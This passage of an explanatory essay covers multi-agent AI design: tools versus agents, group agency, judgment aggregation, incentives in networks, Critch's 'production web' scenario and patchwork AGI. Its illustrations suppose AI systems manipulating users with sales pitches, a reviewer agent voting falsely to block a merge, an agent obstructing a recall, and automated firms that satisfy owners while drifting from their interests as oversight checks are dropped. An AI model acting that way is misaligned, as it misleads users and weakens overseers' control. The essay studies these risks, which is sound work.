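Some researchers divide agency more finely, into four functions that different people or systems can supply. An agent needs goals, awareness of its situation, the ability to plan, and the means to act. People often have all four, but they also rely on others for some of them. The table shows four such arrangements for the laptop purchase.

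| What the assistant does | What it supplies | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests how to choose between laptops the user has described | Planning | A coach |
| Searches the market and tells the user what to buy | Awareness and planning | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment to take at home |
| Haggles and pays for a laptop the user has chosen | Means to act, with some planning | A web designer working from a brief |
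| Finds and buys a laptop on the instruction "something decent under £600" | Everything except the goal | A doctor treating a patient in a coma |

The scaffold connects the parts and determines what passes between them. In the last arrangement, the goal could be a sentence in a text file. This needn't make the system rigid, since the file can also include instructions for when the assistant should ask the user.

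Planning is the hardest function to separate, because a planner with goals of its own may distort its plans to serve them. People can plan for goals they don't share, as a householder does when working out how a burglar would get in. It is less clear whether developers can train a very strong planner without accidentally giving it goals of its own.

A planner can also be biased without an ulterior motive. For example, a friend who never suggests anything illegal leaves out some options but isn't steering anyone towards a particular result. An operator could look for a motive by changing what the planner might gain. If the assistant ranks partner shops higher only when their commissions rise, the commissions are influencing its plans. If it leaves out second-hand shops whatever the commissions are, it probably has a fixed bias.

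This division is offered as a map of possible designs, with no strong claims about which would be easy to build or useful.

### Tools, agents and co-agency

An older proposal was to build AI that gives advice and leaves the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example in the critique excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The software plans routes better than he can, but it has no utility that it seeks to maximise. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his more exact version of the contrast, in which both kinds of program first calculate which action would do best on some measure. A tool then shows the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always choose between the two.

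An agent may be easy to make from a tool, since only the last step differs. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that must find the best plan available with its controller's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. This can happen even if the tool has no goals of its own, as long as its advice is accurate and the controller follows it.

Some researchers have proposed a newer ideal, co-agency, as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. A general agent is supposed to do well almost anywhere and solve people's problems for them, whereas a co-agent is supposed to help almost anyone who uses it do well, as a powered exoskeleton would.

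Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by who carries out the action, while co-agency is about what people become able to do. A shopping site that shows one recommended laptop and a "buy" button is a tool in his sense, but it doesn't help the user understand the market. A co-agency design might let the user create their own comparison page that includes repair costs and leaves out sponsored listings. Supporters expect this kind of personal software to spread as AI makes programming cheaper.

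Proponents of co-agency also see it as a way to reduce the risks from AI, but this depends on a forecast that AI systems will be slow to become good at protecting themselves. They reason that living things are built to care about the bodies that keep them alive, whereas a simulated person would notice the temperature of a simulated room but not that the computer running the simulation was overheating. One researcher who has explained the idea sympathetically finds this step unconvincing, because a little extra information would tell the simulated person which temperature mattered. That objection seems right, especially for systems that can read about their own hardware. Co-agency may still be a good aim for designers who reject the forecast.

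### Do agents outcompete tools?

Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents in any competitive market, partly because people slow things down. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a task takes, and the AI's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a trading algorithm accounts for half the delay in each decision, so even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double the overall speed. That limit would be a crippling disadvantage in high-frequency trading. For the laptop, the limit depends on how much of the time the user takes up. If a purchase takes an hour and the user spends half of it reading search results, the limit is also a factor of two. If the user only spends two minutes approving the payment, the purchase could be up to thirty times faster, and few people would need more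 than that.

People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, human judgement used to improve play. Gwern reports that from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that adapts as results come in can often finish sooner than one with a fixed plan. Similarly, an assistant that can question sellers will learn more than one limited to a fixed set of listings. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when acting helps can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act.

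The proof assumes that nobody responds to abilities an agent has but doesn't use. In the monitor purchase, the user did better when the seller knew that the assistant couldn't send the query. In a network, a limited tool can therefore sometimes do better than an agent, if others can verify the tool's limits.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) finds it plausible that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly everything. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

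Ngo gives his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide. As he wrote, he had to keep and revise an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and it isn't obvious how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing. Ngo accepts that an AI system may consist of modules, but thinks that modules whose roles people can understand will lose to ones that learn how to divide the work. Drexler's translation example supports both his view and Ngo's, because the networks did specialise but nobody assigned them their roles.

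Ngo also asks who would combine the services. An overseer able to do this for any new task would need broad knowledge and might have to follow long-term plans. If it also had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too, in which case they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete.

### What developers have built

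Part of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether an AI system acts, whether a single component holds its goal, and whether that goal is open-ended. Karnofsky thought that tools that don't act should be the default picture of advanced AI. Drexler accepts agents that act and counts them among the services. Gwern's arguments therefore weaken Karnofsky's position much more than Drexler's.

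Gwern's prediction about acting has held up. People now ask AI systems to book travel and write software, and the models in the office tasks worked as agents with tools. The advocacy page *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that laboratories make AIs more agentic because users want it.

Only some designs have a single component that holds the goal. The purchasing assistant has features of both pictures because it combines a general model with search and payment tools built by other firms. The general model does work that Drexler expected to be divided among specialists, but the tools have narrow jobs and no access to the full plan. The supervisor agents described in the previous section resemble Ngo's overseer.

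None of this shows that capable systems need an open-ended goal. The assistant's task ends when the laptop arrives. An operator could remove that limit, without changing the model or its tools, by telling the assistant to keep household spending as low as possible indefinitely. Developers could test Ngo's claim about competition more directly by giving a single agent and a set of limited services the same long tasks and the same computing budget. They would need to count the work of designing the services, because a system that works only after engineers have divided each task by hand may still need a general planner.

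### Finding incentives when no part holds the goal

Suppose an operator tries two search services, neither of which has any data on commissions. One sorts laptops by price and earns the operator £3 in commission per purchase. The other puts the newest listings first and earns £4, because partner shops happen to post new listings more often. The operator keeps the second because it earns more commission, but an auditor who inspects that service will find nothing in it that refers to commissions.

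Kenton and colleagues' test for agents can detect this if the auditor applies it to the selection process. If other shops started paying the commissions, neither service would change how it sorts laptops, but the operator might switch to the first service. The system as a whole would then have responded, over months, although its components hadn't. An analysis of incentives should therefore cover how developers and operators decide which versions to keep, even when every version is fixed.

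The interfaces between components also matter, including what feedback they provide. Suppose the assistant can recommend a laptop that would save the user £40, and the user accepts that recommendation half the time. It can also recommend one that would save £30, with a sales pitch that works nine times in ten.

| Recommendation | Saving if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
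| Better laptop | £40 | 50% | £20 |
| Better pitch | £30 | 90% | £27 |

If the operator scores the assistant on average savings, a more persuasive pitch can earn a higher score. Drexler argues that scoring advice by its results rewards manipulating the client, but that scoring it by what would happen if the client followed it need not. In the causal graph, the second method removes the path from the pitch through the user's decision to the score. The operator has to estimate the savings as if every user had followed the advice, because an average over only those who did would still depend on whom the pitch had persuaded. Drexler warns that even with the right score, competition may favour whichever adviser users find most appealing.

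The person or company that assembles the parts can also add a goal that none of the parts has. In the vote between the three laptops, the result depends on the order of comparison. If the scaffold compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it compares A with C first, C wins and then loses to B. An operator that earns a commission on B can choose the second order and sell B every time, without influencing any of the three services. The operator can also turn a tool into an agent by connecting the tool's recommendations to the payment system.

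A structural causal game of this network should therefore include the operator as a player who decides which services take part, in what order, and what information each receives. If the operator hands those decisions to an AI system and instructs it to maximise revenue, the network again has a central goal-directed agent, even if its other parts are all narrow.

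## When can a group of agents be treated as one agent?

A composite agent is a group that is usefully described as having beliefs and goals. If some of the agents in a network form one, a modeller can replace them all with a single decision-maker. People already predict what companies will do from what the companies want and know, without modelling every employee. Arbel and colleagues expect corporations run by AIs to behave in the same unified way. However, a network of coherent agents may have no coherent goal. For example, when three services vote on laptops, a majority may prefer laptop A to B, B to C, and C to A.

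### What a group needs

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List requires three things of any agent: states that work as beliefs, states that work as goals, and a capacity to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. To check for these, he uses a test proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer treats something as if it had beliefs and goals, which Dennett calls taking the "intentional stance", and checks whether this predicts its behaviour well.

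List thinks that some groups are literally agents. Economists and political scientists explain the behaviour of firms and states by attributing beliefs and goals to them. If we can't explain an entity's behaviour without attributing some property to it, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, just as we have for believing in gravity. One could reply that a detailed enough model of every employee would also explain the firm's behaviour. A modeller can avoid this dispute, because a model of the group as a whole only has to predict well and be simpler than a model of every member.

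Many groups can't be treated as one agent. Ascribing a goal to the pedestrians on a street gives no insight, and List thinks that workers on strike are still separate agents even though they act together. *Collective Wisdom* explains that a group agent needs an organisational structure for forming judgments, such as a voting procedure. Its members may still disagree strongly.

Software can provide this structure for AI agents. Three agents that each send a programmer a report are still separate agents. If the scaffold instead counts their votes and acts on the result, the group has something like beliefs, though these may not be consistent.

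### Three reviewers and a contradiction

Suppose a company has three AI agents review every change to its software. Its policy is to merge a change into the main program if and only if the change passes the tests and is authorised.

| | Do the tests pass? | Is the change authorised? | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
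| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer applies the policy correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem called the discursive dilemma. According to *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018), Kornhauser and Sager first described the problem in courts with several judges, the philosopher Philip Pettit generalised it, and List and Pettit turned it into an impossibility theorem.

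Majority votes on a set of premises can even imply a conclusion that every member of the group rejects. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so every premise gets two votes out of three, but nobody favours buying the guard.

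The theorem shows that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. List and Pettit consider any rule that turns the members' judgments into group judgments and meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which member holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition.

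"Aggregating Sets of Judgments: An Impossibility Result" (List and Pettit, 2002) considers rules for combining individuals' judgments on logically connected propositions into group judgments. The rules must work for any combination of rational individual judgments, treat all individuals equally, and determine the group's judgment on each proposition in the same way from the individuals' judgments on that proposition. The paper proves that no such rule always gives group judgments that are complete (accepting each proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under deduction (accepting whatever follows from what the group already accepts).

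The proof is short for three reviewers. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the group accepts a claim depends only on how many reviewers support it. In the table, "the tests pass", "the change is authorised" and "these are not both true" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the group rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept "the tests pass and the change is authorised", and therefore to accept "the tests pass", which it has rejected.

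A working group therefore has to give something up. The table applies some possible rules to the same votes.

| Rule | Decision | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion | Merge | Systematicity |
| Vote only on whether to merge | Don't merge | A collective view on the reasons |
| Let Reviewer 1 decide everything | Merge | Anonymity |
| Accept only what all three accept | No judgment | Completeness |

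Another way to avoid inconsistent group judgments is to limit how members disagree. Majority voting works for an odd number of members if they can be placed in a line so that, on every question, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other. The group's judgments are then those of the member in the middle. The reviewers can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at one of the two ends.

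Requiring a larger majority also guarantees consistency if a proposition needs the support of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the members, where $k$ is the number of questions. For the three questions here, that means more than two-thirds, or at least seven out of ten reviewers. But the group will often reach no judgment, and List and Pettit warn that a group which acts only on near-agreement may end up in "suspended animation". That may be acceptable in software review, since a delayed change usually does less harm than a bad one.

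Voting on the premises gives the group reasons it can state and defend, but it also lets members manipulate the result. For example, Reviewer 2, which believes the tests pass but wants to stop an unauthorised change, can prevent the merge by falsely voting that the tests fail. Someone also has to decide which questions count as premises, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about this.

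The dilemma can also develop over time. List and Pettit describe a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A group of agents that votes afresh on every question may contradict its earlier decisions even if no member changes its mind. An observer who knows every reviewer's opinions still can't predict the group's decisions without knowing its rule for combining them. A group that decides everything by majority vote may have no consistent beliefs to ascribe to it.

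### Adding up goals

A composite agent also needs a goal. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that there is essentially only one way to build it from the members' goals, under these assumptions:

- Every member is an expected utility maximiser, and they all give events the same probabilities.
- The group is also an expected utility maximiser with those probabilities.
- The group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, and it prefers a gamble that some members prefer and none opposes.

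The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

$$U_{\text{group}} = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n, \qquad w_i > 0$$

The third assumption implies that the group's value for a gamble depends only on each member's expected utility. Suppose the group assigns a value of 6 to an outcome worth 10 to Anna and 0 to Ben, 4 to an outcome worth 0 to Anna and 10 to Ben, and 0 to an outcome worth 0 to both. A coin toss between the first two gives each member an expected utility of 5. The group maximises expected utility, so it must value the toss at 5, the average of 6 and 4. Any other gamble that gives both members an expected utility of 5 must also be worth 5 to the group. Repeating this for other mixtures shows that the group's value is always 0.6 times Anna's utility plus 0.4 times Ben's.

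This means the group cannot care about fairness in itself. A guaranteed 5 for each member is worth no more than the coin toss, and the group would rather give Anna 10 every time. If Anna and Ben are agents sharing ten hours of computing, and each values every hour equally, Anna gets all ten hours. Equal weights would make the group indifferent between all divisions, so even a slight outside incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

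Defenders of the weighted sum reply that the example depends on every hour being equally valuable. If each agent's utility is the square root of the hours it gets, the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Anna about 6.9 hours and Ben about 3.1. Even when every hour is equally valuable, both might agree in advance to give the computing time to whoever turns out to need less of it to get a given result, since each could expect to gain on average. More generally, if members can use lotteries, any agreement that can't be improved for everyone maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

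Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that members would report their utilities honestly or keep to the agreement after losing. Anna might exaggerate how much she can do with an hour, and Ben might withdraw once he learns that he will get nothing. The theorem describes the goal of a group that has solved these problems, and gives no method for solving them.

Differences in belief also make it difficult to treat a group as one agent. Suppose two purchasing agents, acting for different households, form a buying group. Anna's agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to laptop prices falling next week, and Ben's assigns 0.4. Waiting to buy saves £10 if prices fall and costs an extra £10 if they rise.

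If the purchase is for Anna's household alone, her agent expects to gain £6 by waiting and Ben's has no stake, so the group should wait. To prefer waiting, the group must believe that the probability of a price fall is above one half. If the purchase is for Ben's household alone, his agent expects to lose £2 by waiting, so the group should buy now, which requires a probability below one half. No single probability meets both requirements, so the group can't be an expected utility maximiser with one set of beliefs unless it ignores one of its members.

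The members can do better by betting their influence on their predictions, an approach called negotiable reinforcement learning. Suppose the two agents start with equal weights. If prices fall, their weights in later decisions become proportional to the probabilities they gave that outcome, 0.8 and 0.4, so Anna's agent gets two-thirds of the influence. If prices rise, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, and her agent gets a quarter. Both agents can agree to this beforehand, because each expects to gain influence in the futures it thinks likely. But a modeller can no longer describe the group by one fixed utility function, because the group's priorities will depend on whose forecasts come true.

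### Groups with vetoes

Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, looks especially doubtful for a group whose members can each block a change. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that such groups have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation. Suppose one agent scores laptops for value and another for reliability, and the pair swaps laptops only if neither agent objects. If one laptop is better value and the other is more reliable, the pair won't swap either for the other.

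| Laptop | Value score | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| A with a discount and a warranty | 9 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 8 |

A pair holding A won't swap it for B, and a pair holding B won't swap it for A. A pair holding B also won't swap it for the improved A, because the reliability score would fall from 8 to 5. Someone who was indifferent between A and B, and preferred the improved A to the plain one, would make that swap. So the pair isn't indifferent between A and B, and no utility function describes its choices.

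The usual argument against incomplete preferences is that a trader could exploit them. If an agent can't rank A against B, the trader might persuade it to swap A for B, and then B for a damaged A that it also can't rank against B. The pair is safe from this because it refuses the first swap. It accepts only swaps that leave neither agent worse off, so no series of swaps can make either worse off than when it started. To predict what the pair will end up with, an observer has to know which laptop it started with as well as what each agent wants.

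Vetoes can be wasteful, however. Suppose the pair holds A and will get one of two equally likely offers. One would lower the value score by 2 and raise the reliability score by 6, and the other would do the reverse. With vetoes, the pair rejects whichever offer arrives. If the agents agreed in advance to accept either offer, each would gain 2 points on average, and the pair would behave more like a maximiser of the total score. Once the offer arrives, though, one agent will want to back out. Incomplete preferences are therefore more likely to last in groups whose members can't make binding agreements. AI agents might avoid this if they can write their agreements into code that neither controls.

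### The same kind of object at every level

All of these models start with members and work upwards. They don't describe how a group changes its members. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that researchers need a theory of agents composed of other agents that covers influence in both directions. It should meet three requirements:

- A group and its members are the same type of mathematical object. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
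- The theory is expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and groups that gain agency at their members' expense.
- The objects represent intentions in some way, so that they can have beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels. For example, a corporation may want its employees to be more loyal.

The first requirement makes the theory "scale-free", meaning that the same description should work for a department, the company that contains it and the industry that contains the company. Kulveit also uses Dennett's test to decide what counts as an agent at each level. He admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real higher-level agent from a collection of agents.

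In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Kulveit gives the example of a cult. Its members seem to lose some of their agency to the group, but they approve of what they do, and their utility functions match the cult's goals. Harsanyi's sum of their utilities would be high, and they would vote unanimously. In a well-functioning family, by contrast, belonging to the group makes the members more capable of pursuing their own aims. A theory based only on how well goals match can't distinguish the cult from the family.

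The software company could create a mild version of this problem by rewriting a reviewer's instructions whenever that reviewer disagrees with the majority. After a few months, the three reviewers may agree on everything. The discursive dilemma would then be gone and the group would be easier to model as one agent, but three reviews might catch no more mistakes than one. An analyst who studied only the votes would probably conclude that the group was working better.

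Kulveit finds something missing in each existing tool. Game theory mostly describes agents at the same level, and voting theories describe how members influence the group but not how the group influences them. Cartesian frames can divide an agent into parts, but those parts have no goals. Markets allow influence both ways, since traders move prices and prices change what traders do. But buying and selling is a narrow form of interaction, and Kulveit points out that letting traders make deals outside the market would change the outcome.

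He is more hopeful about active inference, which represents both beliefs and goals as predictions, though he considers its mathematics unfinished. He compares the present situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when people understood cooperation and threats informally in many separate fields. So far, hierarchical agency is a list of requirements and examples, with no equations that an engineer could apply to the three reviewers.

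### Markets, auctions and votes

Coalitional agency is a related proposal that describes the mechanisms in more detail. It treats every sophisticated agent as a coalition of subagents, which cooperate and compete and may themselves be coalitions. A coalition needs incentive-compatible procedures, in which each member does best by following the rules. For example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The members bargain over which procedures to use because they can't foresee every decision they will face together.

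The proposal suggests a different procedure for each part of an agent's work:

- Markets produce predictions. Suppose a share pays £1 if a parcel arrives on time and costs 60p. A subagent that puts the chance at 80 per cent expects to make 20p by buying one, and it loses money if it is often wrong.
- Auctions select actions. The subagent that bids most for the right to carry out its plan pays its bid and receives the resulting reward. If it bids £30 for a plan that earns £20, it loses £10, so it has no reason to exaggerate.
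- Votes settle values. No later event shows which values were right, so a market would have nothing to pay out on. One option is to pick a ballot at random and follow it.

Random ballots encourage compromise. Suppose one subagent has 60 per cent of the votes and another has 40 per cent. Each has a favourite plan, worth 10 to itself and nothing to the other. If both vote for their favourites, their expected payoffs are 6 and 4. If a third plan is worth 7 to each, both do better if they both vote for it. However, a subagent may adopt an extreme position first to win concessions.

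If this works, market prices serve as something like the coalition's beliefs, and voting results as something like its goals. The central hypothesis is that expected utility maximisers would often arrive at this arrangement when bargaining over how to make joint decisions.

Researchers have formalised some parts of the proposal. Filan describes logical inductors, which estimate whether mathematical statements are true by running a market among simple traders. Bounded rational inductive agents hold an auction in which small subagents bid to control the next action. Every bidder receives money from time to time, so an unlucky one can eventually bid again. But no theorem shows that bargaining leads to this combination of markets, auctions and votes, and the proposal's author calls the work vague and tentative.

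### Is a mind a coalition?

Filan isn't sure that human minds consist of interacting subagents, and some critics think the coalitional picture is wrong about agents in general. A basic chess engine searches for good moves and scores the resulting positions without any subagents. The AIXI approximation that learned to play Pac-Man has none either, and it keeps its beliefs separate from its goals. Also, if every agent had to be made of agents, each of those would have to be made of further agents, without end.

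Supporters reply that the division into subagents ends with ones whose jobs are very simple, such as picking up a cup within the next second. They also restrict the claim to agents that must form new concepts as they learn. Such an agent may need a subagent that can object to a clever plan because similar plans have failed, even if that subagent can't criticise the plan in the planner's own terms. Merging the two into one model could lose the warning. On this view, coalitions and AIXI become alike only when agents can plan in the real world as exactly as the best engines plan in chess.

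A more troublesome objection is that successful coalitions may stop being coalitions. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with specialised jobs, but it acts so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. Critics expect strong selection to turn subagents into parts of a larger machine in the same way. They also suggest that a coalition could collapse by handing all power to a randomly chosen member. Supporters answer that this would be wasteful when compromise would make everyone better off, as in the vote above.

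Neither side has decisive evidence about minds, but the dispute matters less for networks, because a company's three reviewers are clearly separate systems, whatever goes on inside each of them. If the reviewers become as specialised and closely coordinated as the parts of a man o' war, a single-agent model may predict them well, and their separate goals will matter only when the coordination breaks down.

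A reviewer of Kulveit's post isn't convinced that hierarchy is the right focus, but agrees that researchers need to know when a system of agents counts as one. Under the reviewer's simple mathematical test, a decision shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Each could have intent individually, if each believes that the other will foresee and beat a choice of heads or tails but can't foresee the result of a toss. But the pair has no opponent to confuse, so whatever value it puts on the four possible results, it could do at least as well by choosing one of them directly. Tossing is therefore never its single best choice, and the pair has no collective intent. If one player chooses heads and the other tails, the pair does have collective intent, because that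 choice is uniquely best for a pair that wants exactly that result.

The model gives a definite answer in a case where informal talk of group agency might not. The reviewer calls it extremely simplistic and thinks extending it would first require a better theory of single agents. The model also makes collective intent easy to find, just as a broken thermostat could be said to want exactly 20 degrees.

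### One firm under several descriptions

Researchers who study how different fields recognise agents use the example of a fully automated firm made up of many AI agents. Whether the firm appears aligned, meaning that it does what people want, can depend on how the researchers describe it.

| Description of the firm | What the observer might find | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An economic agent | It obeys market rules and maximises shareholder value | Aligned |
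| A utility maximiser | Its agents pursue the objectives they were given | Aligned |
| One player among many firms | It joins a race that leaves everyone worse off | Misaligned |
| A living system | It has cut the spare capacity it would need to survive a shock | Misaligned |

All four findings can be true at once because they answer different questions. The first measures the firm against the law and its owners' interests, and the third measures it against the interests of everyone its competition affects. So the claim that "the firm is aligned" is incomplete unless it specifies whose interests count and under what circumstances the firm has to serve them.

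The choice between modelling one agent and modelling many is easier to test. Suppose the firm sells laptops and discovers a faulty battery. A recall would cost £20,000 now and save £50,000 in later refunds, so a single profit-maximising agent would order it. But the firm scores its customer support agent on how few complaints it receives each month, and a recall would prompt hundreds. If the support agent blocks the recall, the single-agent model has failed, even if it predicted the firm's prices correctly for years.

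Ordinary trading wouldn't have exposed the failure, because low prices and satisfied customers suited both the firm and the support agent. Before treating a group as one agent, a modeller should therefore look for decisions in which the group's supposed goal conflicts with the goal of a member that could obstruct it. If none are on record, the operator could simulate some.

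## Does good behaviour by each agent make the whole network behave well?

The laptop firm missed its recall because it scored the support agent on the wrong thing. A network can also do badly when every agent has the right goal for its own user and pursues it competently.

Suppose a very large number of purchasing assistants each send a search request to one of two services. The steady service always answers in 1 second. The variable service takes $x$ seconds, where $x$ is the share of all requests that go to it. Each assistant chooses the quicker service for its own user. Since $x$ can't exceed 1, the variable service is never slower than the steady one, so every assistant uses it. Then $x = 1$, and every user waits 1 second.

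The average delay in seconds is

$$(1-x)\times 1 + x \times x = 1 - x + x^2$$

The average delay is lowest when half the requests go to each service ($x = 1/2$). Half then take 1 second and the other half take half a second, for an average of 0.75 seconds, and nobody waits longer than before. But the even split doesn't last, because any assistant using the steady service can halve its user's delay by switching. The assistants would do better as a group if each chose a service by tossing a coin.

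The average delay is a system-level property, meaning that the whole network has it but no single agent does. The owner of the variable service can reduce it by charging each request an amount equal to $x$, where one unit is what a user would pay to save one second. This charge equals the harm that an extra request does to others, since it slightly slows the share $x$ of requests already using the service. Delay and charge on the variable service now add up to $x + x = 2x$, compared with 1 on the steady service, so the assistants settle at $x = 1/2$. Their goals and abilities have not changed, so the fault lay in the rules under which they interacted.

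The charge alone doesn't make users better off. Those on the variable service now wait half a second and pay 0.5, which is as bad as waiting 1 second. The gain goes to the owner, who collects an average of 0.25 per request. Users benefit only if the owner refunds this money to everyone, whichever service they chose.

The right charge also depends on how the delay rises. If the variable service takes $x^{10}$ seconds, it stays fast until it is nearly full. All the assistants still use it and wait 1 second, although sending it only 79 per cent of requests would cut the average wait to about 0.28 seconds. To achieve that split, the owner would have to charge $10x^{10}$.

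Developers could instead give every assistant the goal of reducing everyone's average delay. That would work if every developer did it. But an operator that offered a selfish assistant could then promise its users half-second answers every time, and would probably win customers from the others.

### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) argues that this kind of pressure could defeat efforts to make AI safe one system at a time. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere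 can be easier than persuading one member to leave it.

The search services behave similarly. If an operator with a tenth of the requests moves them to the steady service, its users wait 1 second while everyone else waits 0.9. Its users then have a reason to switch operators, which pushes $x$ back towards 1.

In Critch's main story, the "production web", companies adopt AI software that manages staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Mostly automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for people to follow. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have been harmed. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water. In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original the companies stop using them. All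 three end in the same way because competition removes whatever is slow. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, which keeps the process heading for the same outcome when one participant drops out.

One could blame the disaster on the many companies that each contributed to it, or on the competition that drove them. Critch regards these explanations as compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body. The first suggests giving each system a strong preference for keeping people alive and in charge, while the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thinks both remedies are probably necessary. Some robust processes are also worth encouraging, such as a market in which firms compete to provide good regulation.

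The stories are invented, and they assume that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes refuse to deal with a machine.

### Would well-aligned assistants fix the rules themselves?

Other alignment researchers objected that the AI systems in these stories are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they keep their owners satisfied from day to day while bringing about an outcome the owners would hate. They argued that an automated chief executive that really served the shareholders would explain the danger to the board and help the board reach an agreement with other companies. It would also put at least as much effort into securing drinking water as into building factories.

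The critics also think restraint requires little sacrifice. One estimated that an owner who reinvests 95 per cent of their income, when the average is 99 per cent, would lose only about half their share of the economy while the economy grew 10,000-fold. And a few governments control so much of the world's wealth and force that they could impose a slowdown if competent advisers told them that they would otherwise die.

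Defenders of the argument reply that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can gradually reduce it. Suppose the automated chief executive checks its plans with the board every week. A rival's system stops doing this and closes deals faster. The board tells its own system to stop checking too, and the system warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. The board accepts the risk because it would otherwise fall behind the rival. Every board would prefer that they all keep the weekly check, but none will keep it if the others don't. Each step is also too small to prompt an emergency meeting of governments.

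Both sides can agree that a well-aligned, competent assistant would warn its user. They disagree about whether rivals who have all received the warning can make and enforce an agreement before those who hold back lose too much. The critics think rivals lose little by holding back and that few parties need to agree, while the defenders expect agreement to take a lot of effort and small losses to add up in the meantime.

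With the search services, cooperation depends heavily on the number of parties. Ten operators could agree to have each assistant use the steady service on alternate days, which would give every user an average delay of 0.75 seconds. An operator that cheated by using the variable service every day could cut its own users' average to 0.55 seconds, but the other nine might notice from the traffic. A million anonymous assistants probably couldn't run such a rota, even if each was honest with its user.

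Some of the critics would leave the problem to the AI systems, arguing that well-aligned systems could design more cooperative successors. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that people can't safely delegate the problem this way, and that aligning several powerful systems doesn't sufficiently reduce the risk of a catastrophic failure to bargain. According to Torges, developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that will succeed them.

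The critics' argument seems stronger on extinction, since the production web scenario requires both poor alignment and a long failure to coordinate. Their reply is less convincing for ordinary losses, because people are unlikely to negotiate a treaty over a loss of a quarter of a second, even if it occurs billions of times a day.

### General intelligence without a general agent

A network can also be more capable than any of its members, even if nobody planned it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what would follow if artificial general intelligence (AGI) first appeared this way. They define AGI as the ability to perform any task that people routinely perform. Under their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", it would arise in a group of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and tools.

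A group of agents can, for example, produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent divides up the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. This arrangement is attractive because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks. Standard protocols that let agents find and call one another make it easier. The shift to such groups could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks.

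Drexler had argued that a network of services could do everything a general agent could. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and focus on the safety problem, which is that developers usually test and align one model at a time. A patchwork of agents might have no developer to test it and no clear point at which it came into existence. The researchers suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

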